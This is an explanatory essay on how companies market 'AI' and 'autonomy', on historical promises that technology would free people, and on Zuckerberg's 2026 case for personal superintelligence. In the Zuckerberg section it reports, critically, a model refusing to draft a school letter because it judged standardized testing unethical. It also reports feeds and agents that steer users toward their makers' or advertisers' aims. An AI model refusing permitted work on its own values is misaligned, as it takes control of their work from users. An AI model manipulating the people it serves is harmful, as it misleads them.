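# "AI" and "autonomy" as selling points: what companies promise and what the evidence shows

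## What do companies claim when they sell "AI" and "autonomy"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things once thought to need a human mind, from recognizing faces to drafting letters. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) points out that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other American computer scientists introduced the term in 1955 to describe a research program and raise money for it. People have used it to sell things ever since, and companies now put "AI" on office software, phones and cars, often together with "autonomous", their word for a machine that works with little or no human help. They use both words to promise more free time, more control over one's life, and a healthier or cleaner society. Testing those promises requires first working out what a company has promised, which is often less clear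 than it looks.

### Five kinds of claim

Companies advertising AI products may claim that a product contains AI, performs well, works without human help, benefits its user, or benefits society. Many advertisements combine several of these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

People disagree about what counts as AI, which makes it hard to check whether a product contains it. Rehak uses the phrase "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling almost anything digital "AI", and quotes a 2022 German report on public administration according to which projects described as AI-based often ran on conventional software. The International Trademark Association (INTA) notes that the law has no uniform definition either. An engineer can test a seller's claim by inspecting the product only if the seller specifies what "AI" means, for example a model trained on data rather than rules that a programmer wrote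 by hand.

The examples of claims about performance, independence and user gain all come from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to businesses as an add-on to Word, Excel and its other office programs. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a ruling on how Microsoft advertised it. The US advertising industry set up the Division, which is not a court, in 1971 to police itself.

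On performance, Microsoft had advertised that Copilot could condense "large amounts of data" into simple summaries, and the Division accepted its demonstrations as support. Copilot had limits of 80,000 words for summarizing and 3,000 for rewriting, which Microsoft disclosed only on support pages that the advertising didn't link to. The Division let the claim stand because Microsoft's diagnostic records showed that very few users ever reached those limits. Demonstrations were enough because Microsoft claimed only that Copilot *can* do this. A claim about how often it succeeds would need a count of errors over a fair sample of ordinary tasks.

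Microsoft also described Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". The Division took this to mean continuous action with fewer manual steps, but found that Business Chat, the chatbot part of Copilot, could only produce text. A user who wanted a Word document or a set of slides had to copy the text and paste it into the other program. Much bigger claims of independence can be checked the same way, by listing everything that people still do, including setting up, watching, correcting and taking over, and by counting the seller's own staff as well as the customer.

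Microsoft advertised that 67% of users "say they are more productive" within six weeks, 70% by the tenth week and 75% after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The Division objected that the survey recorded a feeling of productivity, and that people who know a tool is meant for productivity may answer accordingly. The word "say" was not enough of a qualification for a claim with such exact percentages and time frames. Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it, which is reasonable, but the survey still didn't measure productivity. A comparison of finished work from similar people with and without Copilot, including the time spent checking its output, would settle the matter. Microsoft had also made specific claims about speed (everyday tasks 29% faster, first drafts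 43% faster), but it withdrew them during the inquiry, so the Division never ruled on whether they were true.

Some companies promise users power more than speed. An empowerment claim is a promotional statement that a product gives people more ability, choice or power. Mark Zuckerberg made a prominent one in his 2025 letter for Meta, where he wrote about personal empowerment. Hours saved are weak evidence for such a claim. Better evidence would show what people can now decide that they could not before.

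Claims about society are the hardest to test. In *Accelerating climate action with AI*, two Google executives, Matias and Brandt (2023), wrote that AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. They cited a new report by Google and Boston Consulting Group. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced the figure to a 2021 blog post in which the same consultancy had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. By then Google had also used it in a policy roadmap for the European Union. Campaign groups commissioned Joshi's study, and its tone is hostile throughout, but anyone can check how it traced the figure. The figure may still turn out to be roughly right, but very little evidence supports it.

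*AI greenwashing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Joshi found a similar pattern in a broader count of more than 150 climate claims by AI companies and by organizations such as the International Energy Agency. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi also found that most of the claimed benefits came from older, narrow systems, while most of the growth in energy use comes from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. If that is correct, claims about the benefits of "AI" mostly concern different systems from the ones driving the growth in energy use. As Desmarais notes, these findings don't rule out a real benefit, and the Agency has suggested that AI could lower emissions by up to 5% by 2035. To confirm such a number, researchers would have to compare emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without AI, then subtract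 the emissions that AI causes.

### Fact, forecast and puffery

Matias and Brandt's post also illustrates a distinction that applies to all five kinds of claim. They wrote that fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps had helped prevent an estimated 2.4 million metric tons of emissions since October 2021. That is a statement of fact, already true or false, even though nobody can measure unburned fuel directly and the estimate must rest on assumptions about the routes drivers would otherwise have taken.

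The 5–10% by 2030 is a forecast, so nobody can check the outcome yet. But we can already check whether the forecaster had good grounds, which is why a blog post from 2021 matters. The wording also makes the claim hard to disprove. Matias and Brandt wrote that AI "has the potential to help mitigate" these emissions, so if emissions don't fall, a defender can always reply that the potential was there and people wasted it.

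The remark that AI can have "a transformative effect on climate progress" is close to puffery, which is praise too vague or subjective for a court to treat as a statement of fact. No measurement would show that an effect was not transformative.

Some claims are hard to classify. The Division consulted a dictionary and held that "seamlessly", which looks like puffery, was in context a checkable claim about manual steps. Courts and regulators have their own tests. A precise figure can also be mistaken for a result when it is a forecast. Microsoft had advertised a "112% to 457% projected ROI", or return on investment, over three years of using Copilot. It withdrew this forecast along with its claims about speed.

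### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described city-states that governed themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity "to be one's own person", which means living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. This is personal autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life by their own aims. It differs from freedom, which concerns whether people can do what they want, because it concerns whether those wants are really theirs. A video app that offered someone far more films while quietly shaping what they came to like would increase their freedom but reduce their autonomy.

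The engineering use of "autonomous" has a different origin. On an assembly line, designers fix both the goal and every step toward it. Rehak explains that "autonomous" originally meant having some flexibility about the steps, while the goal still came from outside. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this weak autonomy and reserves "strong autonomy" for an agent that, as in Kant's moral philosophy, sets its own goals and values. This distinction is less clear for an AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, because it may choose many subgoals itself even though someone else gave it the task.

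Sellers usually use "autonomy" in the simpler sense of machine autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person acting, watching or stepping in. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the philosophers Nida-Rümelin and Gabriel, who object that this usage blurs autonomy with automatic operation. Rehak would prefer "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". Carmakers have not followed this suggestion, and Tesla, for example, uses the name "Full Self-Driving".

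Advertisers can use the double meaning of "autonomy" to imply that an autonomous product makes its customer more autonomous. An invented advertisement might read, "Meet the fully autonomous assistant. It runs your inbox, your calendar and your bills. Live life on your own terms." The first two sentences describe the machine and the last describes the customer. The reader has to infer that the assistant saves them work, that this gives them free time, and that they can then live as they like. Any of those steps can fail. The assistant may need constant checking, an employer may fill the free hours with more work, or the assistant may make bookings and payments according to its maker's priorities. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a related warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy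 of the people behind them. In those debates the confusion hides who is responsible, while in the advertisement it attributes a property of the product to the customer.

How independently a machine acts does not determine how much autonomy people have. Suppose a hospital buys software that assigns every nurse's shifts and fills gaps overnight without a manager's involvement. The software is almost fully autonomous, but a nurse who wants Thursdays off for an evening class cannot ask for them, swap shifts, or find out why she is on nights again. Now suppose the ward replaces the software with a paper grid, where the nurses write in their own names and trade shifts among themselves. The nurse gets Thursdays off, and the nurses have more autonomy even though no machine is involved.

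The two are compatible, though. If the software had to treat the nurse's Thursdays as a fixed rule, it could still run unattended and she would still get to her class. The cases differ in who sets the aims, which can't be judged from how much work the machine does alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that self-government doesn't guarantee better options, a limit that an advertiser is unlikely to mention. If the ward is short of staff, every free square on the paper grid may be a bad one.

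### AI washing

Sellers who stretch the truth about AI have given rise to a term of their own. AI washing is the practice of claiming that a product or firm uses AI, or uses more capable AI, than it does. The model for the phrase is greenwashing, which *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), following the Oxford English Dictionary, defines as misleading the public by falsely presenting a person, company or product as environmentally responsible. Strunk, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing*, complain that descriptions of AI washing seldom get beyond this analogy. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, does get further, with a typology that pairs six forms of AI washing with their green counterparts:

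| Form | Example with AI | Green counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is absent | A workflow of fixed rules, rebranded as "AI-powered" | "100% eco-friendly" with no certification |
| Overstated autonomy or capability | A service with people in the loop, sold as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy" | A hybrid car called "zero-emissions" |
| Vague terms | "Smart" or "deep learning" with no technical detail | "Green" or "natural" with no criteria |
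| Token AI | A basic ready-made model that changes no outcome | A small "recycled" label on a polluting process |
| Omitted limits | Silence about staff who review outputs by hand | Silence about suppliers' emissions |
| Ethics washing | An AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits | A sustainability pledge with no change in practice |

The core of AI washing is claiming AI that isn't there or overstating a system's autonomy, because both are false statements about the system itself. Ethics washing is about how a company behaves. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, extends "AI washing" to any overselling of AI's benefits that glosses over its risks. Google's climate figure might qualify under that definition, even though nobody doubts that Google uses AI. The narrower meaning seems better because it separates whether the AI exists from whether it helps.

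Greenwashing and exaggerated AI claims both depend on buyers being unable to see what is behind the claims. Elsayed argues that AI claims are harder to verify, because auditors can certify environmental claims, whereas checking an AI system takes expertise and access to a company's internal systems. That argument is persuasive about what a product contains but less so about what it does, because customers can start to test that by timing the product on a list of tasks. Dhanorkar blames exaggerated AI claims on a lack of standards, disclosure rules, outside checks and penalties, all of which made greenwashing riskier but did not end it. Volkswagen's emissions cheating cost the company more than $30 billion, and in 2023 the United Nations Environment Programme was still finding "vague and inflated" claims in fast fashion.

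Commentators also apply the term "AI washing" to employers who blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. The marketing agency Akepa includes corporate restructuring presented as AI-driven in its definition.

### Who the claims are for

Companies don't make these claims only to customers. In April 2026 Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced that it would pivot to AI. The announcement was vague, and Dhanorkar recounts that the share price rose by 600%. Allbirds had no AI product to sell, so the response came from investors. Once Google's emissions figure was in a policy roadmap, it was addressed to governments, which decide on rules and permits. Elsayed lists investors, customers and business partners as audiences. Recruits probably belong on that list too, because Elsayed also describes firms whose "AI research department" exists mainly for marketing, and a scientist who took a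 job there would have more to lose than most customers. The general public also matters, because people vote and live near data centers even if they never buy anything.

One company may tell these groups different things, because it writes advertisements to win sales and terms of use to limit its liability. For example, Microsoft's terms of use, last updated in October 2025, described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warned people not to rely on it for important advice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. Readers scornfully compared this with years of advertising about productivity, and Microsoft replied that the wording was outdated. The clause was in the terms for individuals, and businesses have different ones, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool*.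 The contradiction was therefore smaller than it looked, though Microsoft had given both products the same name.

In the advertising case, Microsoft argued in its defense that its main readers were technical and business managers, who could question a sales representative during a buying process of about nine months. The Division answered that non-technical buyers would also read the claims because they were on a public website, and that a later conversation with a salesperson cannot correct a misleading claim that drew the customer in.

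## Where does the promise that technology makes people freer come from?

Zuckerberg's letter about personal empowerment is part of a tradition older than computers. Since at least the 1830s, inventors, politicians and companies have told the public that a new machine will set people free, and enough time has passed to check several of those promises. Most of them depended on a technical advance that did happen, such as faster messages or power sent by wire, but whether it made people freer is disputed.

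### The telegraph and electricity

Samuel Morse, who developed the American telegraph, predicted in 1838 that its wires would soon carry news everywhere, "making in fact one neighborhood of the whole country". Twenty years later, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick argued that isolation keeps nations hostile, and that once the telegraph let them exchange thoughts, it would be "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". The telegraph did not prevent the American Civil War, which began in 1861. In *Communication as Culture*, the communication scholar James Carey compares these predictions with that of an anonymous writer, quoted in 1857, who expected a telegraph line to India to "consolidate British power and strengthen British rule". Carey thinks this writer understood the telegraph's effects better, because before the undersea cables it was hard to tell whether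 London or its colonial governors made policy, and afterward London could dictate it.

The telegraph helped other people too. With it, the Boston and Worcester Railroad no longer needed to keep horses every five miles for riders to race along the track and warn of collisions. But faster messages help whoever sends them, including generals and colonial offices.

Reformers made a more specific promise about electricity. A steam engine has to stand close to the machines it drives, which favors big factories in crowded cities. Electricity can travel by wire to a village workshop, so the German industrialist Werner von Siemens expected people working at home to compete with factories. Gifford Pinchot, governor of Pennsylvania in the 1920s, hoped for a civilization "happier, freer, and fuller of opportunity", provided that people controlled the new power. By 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt was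 complaining that industry had stayed centralized out of "sheer inertia". He wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation that built dams and sold power in the South, to show the alternative. David Lilienthal, one of its directors, promised an end to drudgery and power so cheap that it "will hardly be reckoned in cost".

In a 1970 essay, which Carey revised for the book, he and John Quirk call this language "the rhetoric of the electrical sublime". They conclude that electrification brought the promised productivity but not the decentralization. Large utilities and manufacturers took control of the technology, and the TVA became an ordinary bureaucracy. Carey and Quirk say little about households, though, and a family that no longer pumped water by hand had gained free time, whatever happened to local democracy. The historian David Nye pays more attention to such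 people in *Electrifying America* (1990), where he treats electrification as the sum of many choices by homes, towns and companies, and not as a technology that had to produce a particular kind of society. In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), he explains the appeal of the grand language by describing the almost religious awe that Americans shared at railroads, bridges and electric lights.

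### How computers came to stand for freedom

In the early 1960s many American students associated computers with the army and large corporations, which made them an unlikely symbol of liberation. *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), by the historian Fred Turner, explains how that changed. Turner separates the New Left, which organized and protested, from what he calls the New Communalists, who moved to rural communes and hoped to change society by changing minds. The New Communalists distrusted politics but liked tools, and Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, launched in 1968, recommended stoves and tents to them alongside books on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, which had grown out of military research.

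Most of the communes soon collapsed, but Brand and his circle carried their vocabulary of tools, community and self-reliance into computing, first through an online forum called the WELL and later through *Wired* magazine. Computer companies could now sell their products as a means of personal liberation to people who had never joined a movement. Kevin Kelly, who worked with Brand before helping to start *Wired*, declared a "moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world". Lucas, in *The Critical Net Critic*, quotes this as propaganda for American industry. Turner's history suggests that much of this rhetoric was sincere. It also contains a warning, because communes that refused formal rules often came under the sway of a few charismatic men.

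Apple turned the idea into a television advertisement that ran during the Super Bowl in January 1984. Rows of gray, shaven-headed men stare at a dictator on a giant screen until a woman runs in and hurls a hammer through it. A narrator then announces the Macintosh and says "you'll see why 1984 won't be like '1984'", a reference to George Orwell's novel. Apple implied that the computer would make people freer by moving computing power from institutions to individuals, but it never showed the computer at work, and the advertisement contained almost nothing a buyer could test.

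The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had made a far more careful case a year earlier in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). American law protected printers strongly and broadcasters weakly, partly because radio frequencies were limited. Pool saw that print was moving onto electronic networks and feared that it would get only the weaker protection there. He thought that speech is freer when equipment is cheap and widely dispersed than when it is scarce and centralized, which makes control easier. Whether technology would make people freer therefore depended, in his view, on how people built the networks and what the law allowed.

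Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, attached no such conditions. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told governments that the online world was "naturally independent of the tyrannies you seek to impose on us". He accepted that they would go on ruling people's bodies by force within their borders, but thought that force could not reach minds meeting online. He promised that people online would spread across the planet "so that no one can arrest our thoughts".

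Barlow's immediate target was a new American telecommunications law. In the email accompanying *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that the law threatened people with a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. The Supreme Court struck down the law's indecency provisions in 1997, so in this case a branch of government protected speech on the internet. The declaration "rapidly went viral", according to Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* (2016).

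### Three arguments against the promise

Critics didn't wait to see how things turned out. Five months after Apple's advertisement, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, coined a word for "the almost religious conviction" that computers and electronic information will automatically produce a better world. One of his examples was the writer James Martin, who in 1981 had expected computers to take over most boring jobs, give people enough leisure and help avoid environmental destruction. Winner broke the political version of this belief into four steps:

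1. People lack information.
2. Information is knowledge.
3. Knowledge is power.
4. Wider access to information makes a society more democratic and more equal.

Winner thought every step of this argument was faulty. A new library does little for people who read badly, so supplying information is not enough to educate them. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, but that knowledge gives the farmer no say in government. Democracy depends on people claiming the right to rule and acting together, which a data network can't do for them. Powerful organizations also buy computers. Winner wrote that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force.

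Winner expected multinational companies, government bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces to benefit most from computerization, and he warned that a record of everyone's daily transactions could frighten people into passivity. That warning remains sound, but he imagined users sitting alone in front of screens fed from a central source and did not foresee how many of them would use networks to organize. He accepted that a computerized society could become more equal if people worked at it, but rejected the idea that this would happen automatically.

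In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron asked why such different people believed the promise, and described a blend of hippie hopes for self-expression and free-market faith in the entrepreneur. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, stress that the parts contradict each other and that technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change by itself, holds them together. A public square where everyone speaks as an equal differs from a marketplace where companies serve those who can pay, but people who think technology will inevitably deliver both don't have to choose between them.

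Barbrook and Cameron added that public money had paid for much of the early internet. That is true, but it is more about who deserves credit for the internet than about whether it made users freer. According to the publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a later edition of the essay, Silicon Valley's admirers dismissed Barbrook and Cameron as "looney lefties", but the corporate takeover of the internet has since vindicated them. *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), which draws on an interview with Barbrook, reports that he was ambivalent about California.

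In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the belief that the internet naturally favors the oppressed. Dictators can use it for surveillance and propaganda, and citizens with endless entertainment may lose interest in politics. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he criticized "solutionism", the habit of treating complicated social conditions as neat problems with technical answers. For instance, an app that reminds poor families to eat vegetables addresses forgetfulness but not the price of vegetables. This is a good reason to ask who defined the problem, but the app might still help families who do forget, and only a trial could show whether it does.

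### What happened to freedom on the internet

The internet has existed long enough to test these arguments. Freedom House, an American nonprofit that promotes democracy, launched its *Freedom on the Net* index in 2011. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) describes widespread optimism at the time that information technology would help democratic movements. The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reports that internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries covered and improved in 8.

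The worst fall was in Iran, where protesters organized partly through social media in January 2026 and the authorities answered with mass killings, arrests and a near-total internet shutdown lasting 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government cut most of the population off for about 88 days. Providers later sold "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance. In Kyrgyzstan, the government ordered all providers to route international traffic through one state company, the kind of bottleneck Pool had worried about. Even in the United States, which Freedom House rates Free, police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. Barlow underestimated how much governments can restrict speech by controlling cables and arresting people.

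Under its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, Freedom House scores each country on 21 questions, worth up to 25 points for access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for users' rights. Countries with 70 points or more are Free, and those below 40 are Not Free. Budget cuts have weakened the assessment. In 2025 Freedom House stopped using outside authors to draft each country's scores and relied on its staff, with experts checking most of the results, and in 2026 it paused coverage of 34 countries. This year's counts therefore can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

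*Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) notes that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House's index rates Free. That figure leaves out free countries that Freedom House doesn't cover. It also depends heavily on the United States, which by a rough calculation has about half of the users in the group. The United States scored 73, so losing four points would remove it from the group and cut the figure by about half. *Freedom Is Not Free License* (ITIF, 2020) objected that the method unfairly penalizes countries like the United States and should concentrate on true violations such as political persecution. That objection matters for countries near a rating threshold but hardly matters for countries far from one, such as Iran.

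A bigger limitation is that the index mostly leaves out what people gained by getting online. Only 9 of its 100 points depend on infrastructure and on whether people can afford or reach a connection. The share of the world's population that is online has grown from about 1% when Barlow wrote to 76%, or 6.3 billion people, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU also estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. The typical price of a mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2% of average national income per person. The gains are uneven, with 93% of people online in rich countries and 32% in the poorest, and these figures don't measure what people do online. Still, someone with a censored phone may be able to learn more and reach more people than their parents could with no phone, even if their country's score falls every year.

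The decline also doesn't show that the internet made people less free. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) reports that political rights and civil liberties in general worsened in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. Governments that were becoming more repressive anyway would have brought the internet under control too. The two countries that improved most, Bangladesh and the Gambia, did so after removing repressive leaders. Morozov and Winner seem right that the network doesn't determine the politics. But a government that shuts down the internet during protests must think it is of some use to protesters.

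### Free Basics

Companies have also presented internet access itself as a source of freedom. Facebook's Free Basics, which began as Internet.org, made deals with mobile operators so that people with phones could use a selection of websites without paying for data. In December 2015, Zuckerberg defended it in the *Times of India* by comparing it to public libraries and hospitals. People who could not afford data would get health advice, job listings and Facebook.

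Indian campaigners objected that Facebook set the conditions for joining Free Basics, so millions of new users might mistake one company's selection for the whole internet. They defended net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all online content alike. Facebook prompted its users to send messages of support to the telecom regulator, but many didn't address the questions the regulator had asked. On February 8, 2016, twenty years to the day after Barlow's declaration, the regulator barred operators from charging different prices for different content. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

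The ban took the free sites away from people who had no other internet access. It looks better in hindsight because a new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market that September with months of free data, and the price war that followed made the full internet cheap for Indians. The regulator could not have counted on that, and in a country without such competition a limited free service might be better than none. Free Basics gave its users more options but did less for their personal autonomy, because Facebook's rules determined which options they had.

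### What old promises can tell us about a new one

We can't calculate a failure rate from this history, because Carey, Quirk and Winner picked quotations to make a point, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of past forecasts that includes the modest ones. Winner quotes J. A. Etzler, who promised in 1842 a paradise "within ten years", with palaces for all and no work. That paradise never came, but neither has the disaster through entropy that, according to Carey and Quirk, obsessed the historian Henry Adams. It is also possible to judge a technology too early. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and a critic who gave up on electricity in 1900 would have missed most of its benefits.

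Old cases are more useful for showing where a promise is likely to fail. Readers of today's essays by AI executives can ask who will own the system, who can switch it off or watch its users, and what has to change besides the technology. The answers may differ this time, because the telegraph and the internet mainly carry messages between people, whereas an AI system can do some of the work itself. Winner's point that information isn't knowledge applies less to software that drafts a tenant's appeal against eviction than to a database of housing law. His hang glider comparison is harder to answer, because the landlord can use the same software and may be able to afford a better version.

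## How do AI company leaders argue that their products will set people free?

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, argues in an open letter of August 10, 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, that everyone should have their own superintelligence, so that a landlord, for example, wouldn't have better software than a tenant. Superintelligence means AI more capable than people across most intellectual tasks, and Zuckerberg expects people to be using it "in the next few years". Each person would have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career, money and hobbies, and together these agents would keep anyone from becoming too powerful. The letter is worth reading closely because it gives an argument, which many promises of this kind do not.

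### Why Zuckerberg wants many superintelligences

Zuckerberg argues that a single superintelligence could never be good for everyone, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He therefore wants to spread superintelligence as widely as possible. Billions of people and businesses would have agents with competing aims, which would check one another as companies do in a market and institutions do in a democracy. He calls this a balance of power and expects it to protect freedom against companies, governments and AI itself. He adds that most other labs build AI for institutions while Meta builds it for individuals, so people's freedom depends partly on which company wins.

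Zuckerberg gives a good example of the trouble that disagreements about ethics can cause. He writes that an unnamed leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. A teacher who sees nothing wrong with such tests then loses some control over their work because of an AI company's opinions.

But disagreement alone doesn't justify his conclusion. One public library can serve Catholics and atheists because the librarians let readers choose their books. A single AI system could also help people with opposed aims, within limits, and Meta's plan looks rather like that, since one company would train the models and set the "legal and safety boundaries" for billions of agents. Differing values are a good reason to give users a lot of say, but they don't determine how many systems there should be or who should own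 them.

Zuckerberg's argument still depends on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He defines it as an agent sharing its user's goals, and reasons that people won't adopt agents they distrust. If billions of people are using and scrutinizing them, he writes, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, describes a counterexample in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" because they keep people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Billions of people use such feeds, and Meta runs two of the biggest. An agent could become just as popular while steering its users in ways they would reject if they noticed.

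### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg supports the balance of power with three thought experiments. Each compares a world where one party has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it:

- **Lawyer.** Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today.
- **Cybersecurity.** Someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use them to repair the weaknesses, and every system would be safer.
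- **Business.** A company with the only superintelligence would beat all its competitors. If everyone had one, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would prosper.

In each pair the second world is clearly better. PPC Land, a news site about the advertising industry, points out that Zuckerberg leaves out the world in between, the one people already live in, where access is broad but unequal. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that the company's typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user. Part of that gap is surely choice, since many people don't have much to ask.

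Wide access to AI agents helps people most when a fixed standard decides the matter and least when they compete directly, where unequal access matters more. Suppose a tenant's free agent finds that her eviction notice gave her too few days. She wins however good the landlord's agent is, and she is much better off than she would have been with no lawyer. But if the dispute is over whose account of a broken boiler is more convincing, the outcome may depend on the difference between the two agents. A landlord who pays for a far more thorough search of past cases could then keep the advantage that landlords have now.

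The business example is the weakest because businesses mostly compete directly. Zuckerberg himself writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" among AI labs. If so, the difference between a free AI agent and an expensive one should matter a good deal to a bakery competing with a supermarket chain, though the bakery's customers may benefit from the competition either way.

Defenders in cybersecurity have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Widely available tools help defenders. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recently relied on open models to patch weaknesses during a security incident. But a hospital still has to install a fix before someone attacks, and Zuckerberg seems to accept that universal access won't ensure this. He proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers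 can secure critical systems early, and he writes that defenders must "always have a greater balance of power and resources".

This balance differs from the one in the thought experiments. Zuckerberg wants individuals to be roughly equal in power and the state to be stronger than any of them. Most democracies work this way, but they rely on courts and elections to restrain the state, and giving people more AI does not create either.

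The balance hardly works against biological weapons, because having a capable AI agent doesn't protect anyone from somebody else's virus. For these, Zuckerberg turns to other measures, such as controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He would change course "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but that could be too late in a pandemic.

### When one company supplies everyone's agent

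A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a lawsuit. But if a tenant and a landlord in a dispute both use Meta's agent, one company decides how hard each agent works and what it will refuse to do. A flaw in the model would also affect millions of people at once. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI, which anyone can examine and modify, is important. But Lane says that only Meta will benefit if everyone uses Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

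Zuckerberg offers some safeguards. He wants several labs to build models with different values, and he promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. On the day he published the letter, Meta also announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer. Anyone with a copy can keep using it whatever Meta decides later, which is a real check on the company. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review each release against them. But Zuckerberg himself calls Meta "a founder-controlled company", and a founder who controls the votes can usually replace the directors.

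None of this settles whom the agent works for when money is at stake. Zuckerberg describes an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake and then orders the ingredients. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and PPC Land asks whose goals will come first when a customer's agent meets an advertising system that works for Meta and its advertisers. If a flour company could pay to have the agent order its brand, the family would still get their cake but would not really have chosen the flour. Zuckerberg's promise that agents will serve "their goals, not ours" should rule this out.

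### Selling extra computing power by auction

Meta plans free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would pay for it through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says it will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but gives no rules for it.

An ordinary auction values things by what bidders will pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose 100 hours of extra computing are for sale on a busy evening. A property company wants all of them to prepare its eviction cases and will pay up to $40 an hour. A hundred tenants each want one hour, which might save their home, but none can pay more than $15. The company gets all 100 hours for just over $15 each. Meta could truthfully call this the lowest price that matched supply to demand. The tenants would keep their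 free agents, but the auction would restore the unfairness that the lawyer example was supposed to remove. Meta could avoid this, for example by giving everyone an equal allowance before the bidding starts.

Sam Altman's answer to a shortage of computing power is to build more of it. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his warning that without enough infrastructure AI will become "mostly a tool for rich people". In a later post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, he imagined having to choose between using ten gigawatts of computing to cure cancer and using it to tutor every student on earth. If computing became cheap enough, people could have as much as they could use, and it would hardly matter who could pay the most for it.

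Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it to invent valuable new things than to automate existing jobs. His argument depends on computing power staying scarce, though he also wants more data centers. PPC Land objects that Meta brings in more than $75 billion a year from Advantage+, its software that automates work advertising buyers used to do. If computing power were auctioned, an employer who expects to save a salary might well outbid an inventor with an uncertain idea.

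### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the balance of power. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any lab that doesn't let them do so will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. As a remedy, he proposes that Meta and other companies keep the "significant majority" of their computing power working on people's own goals.

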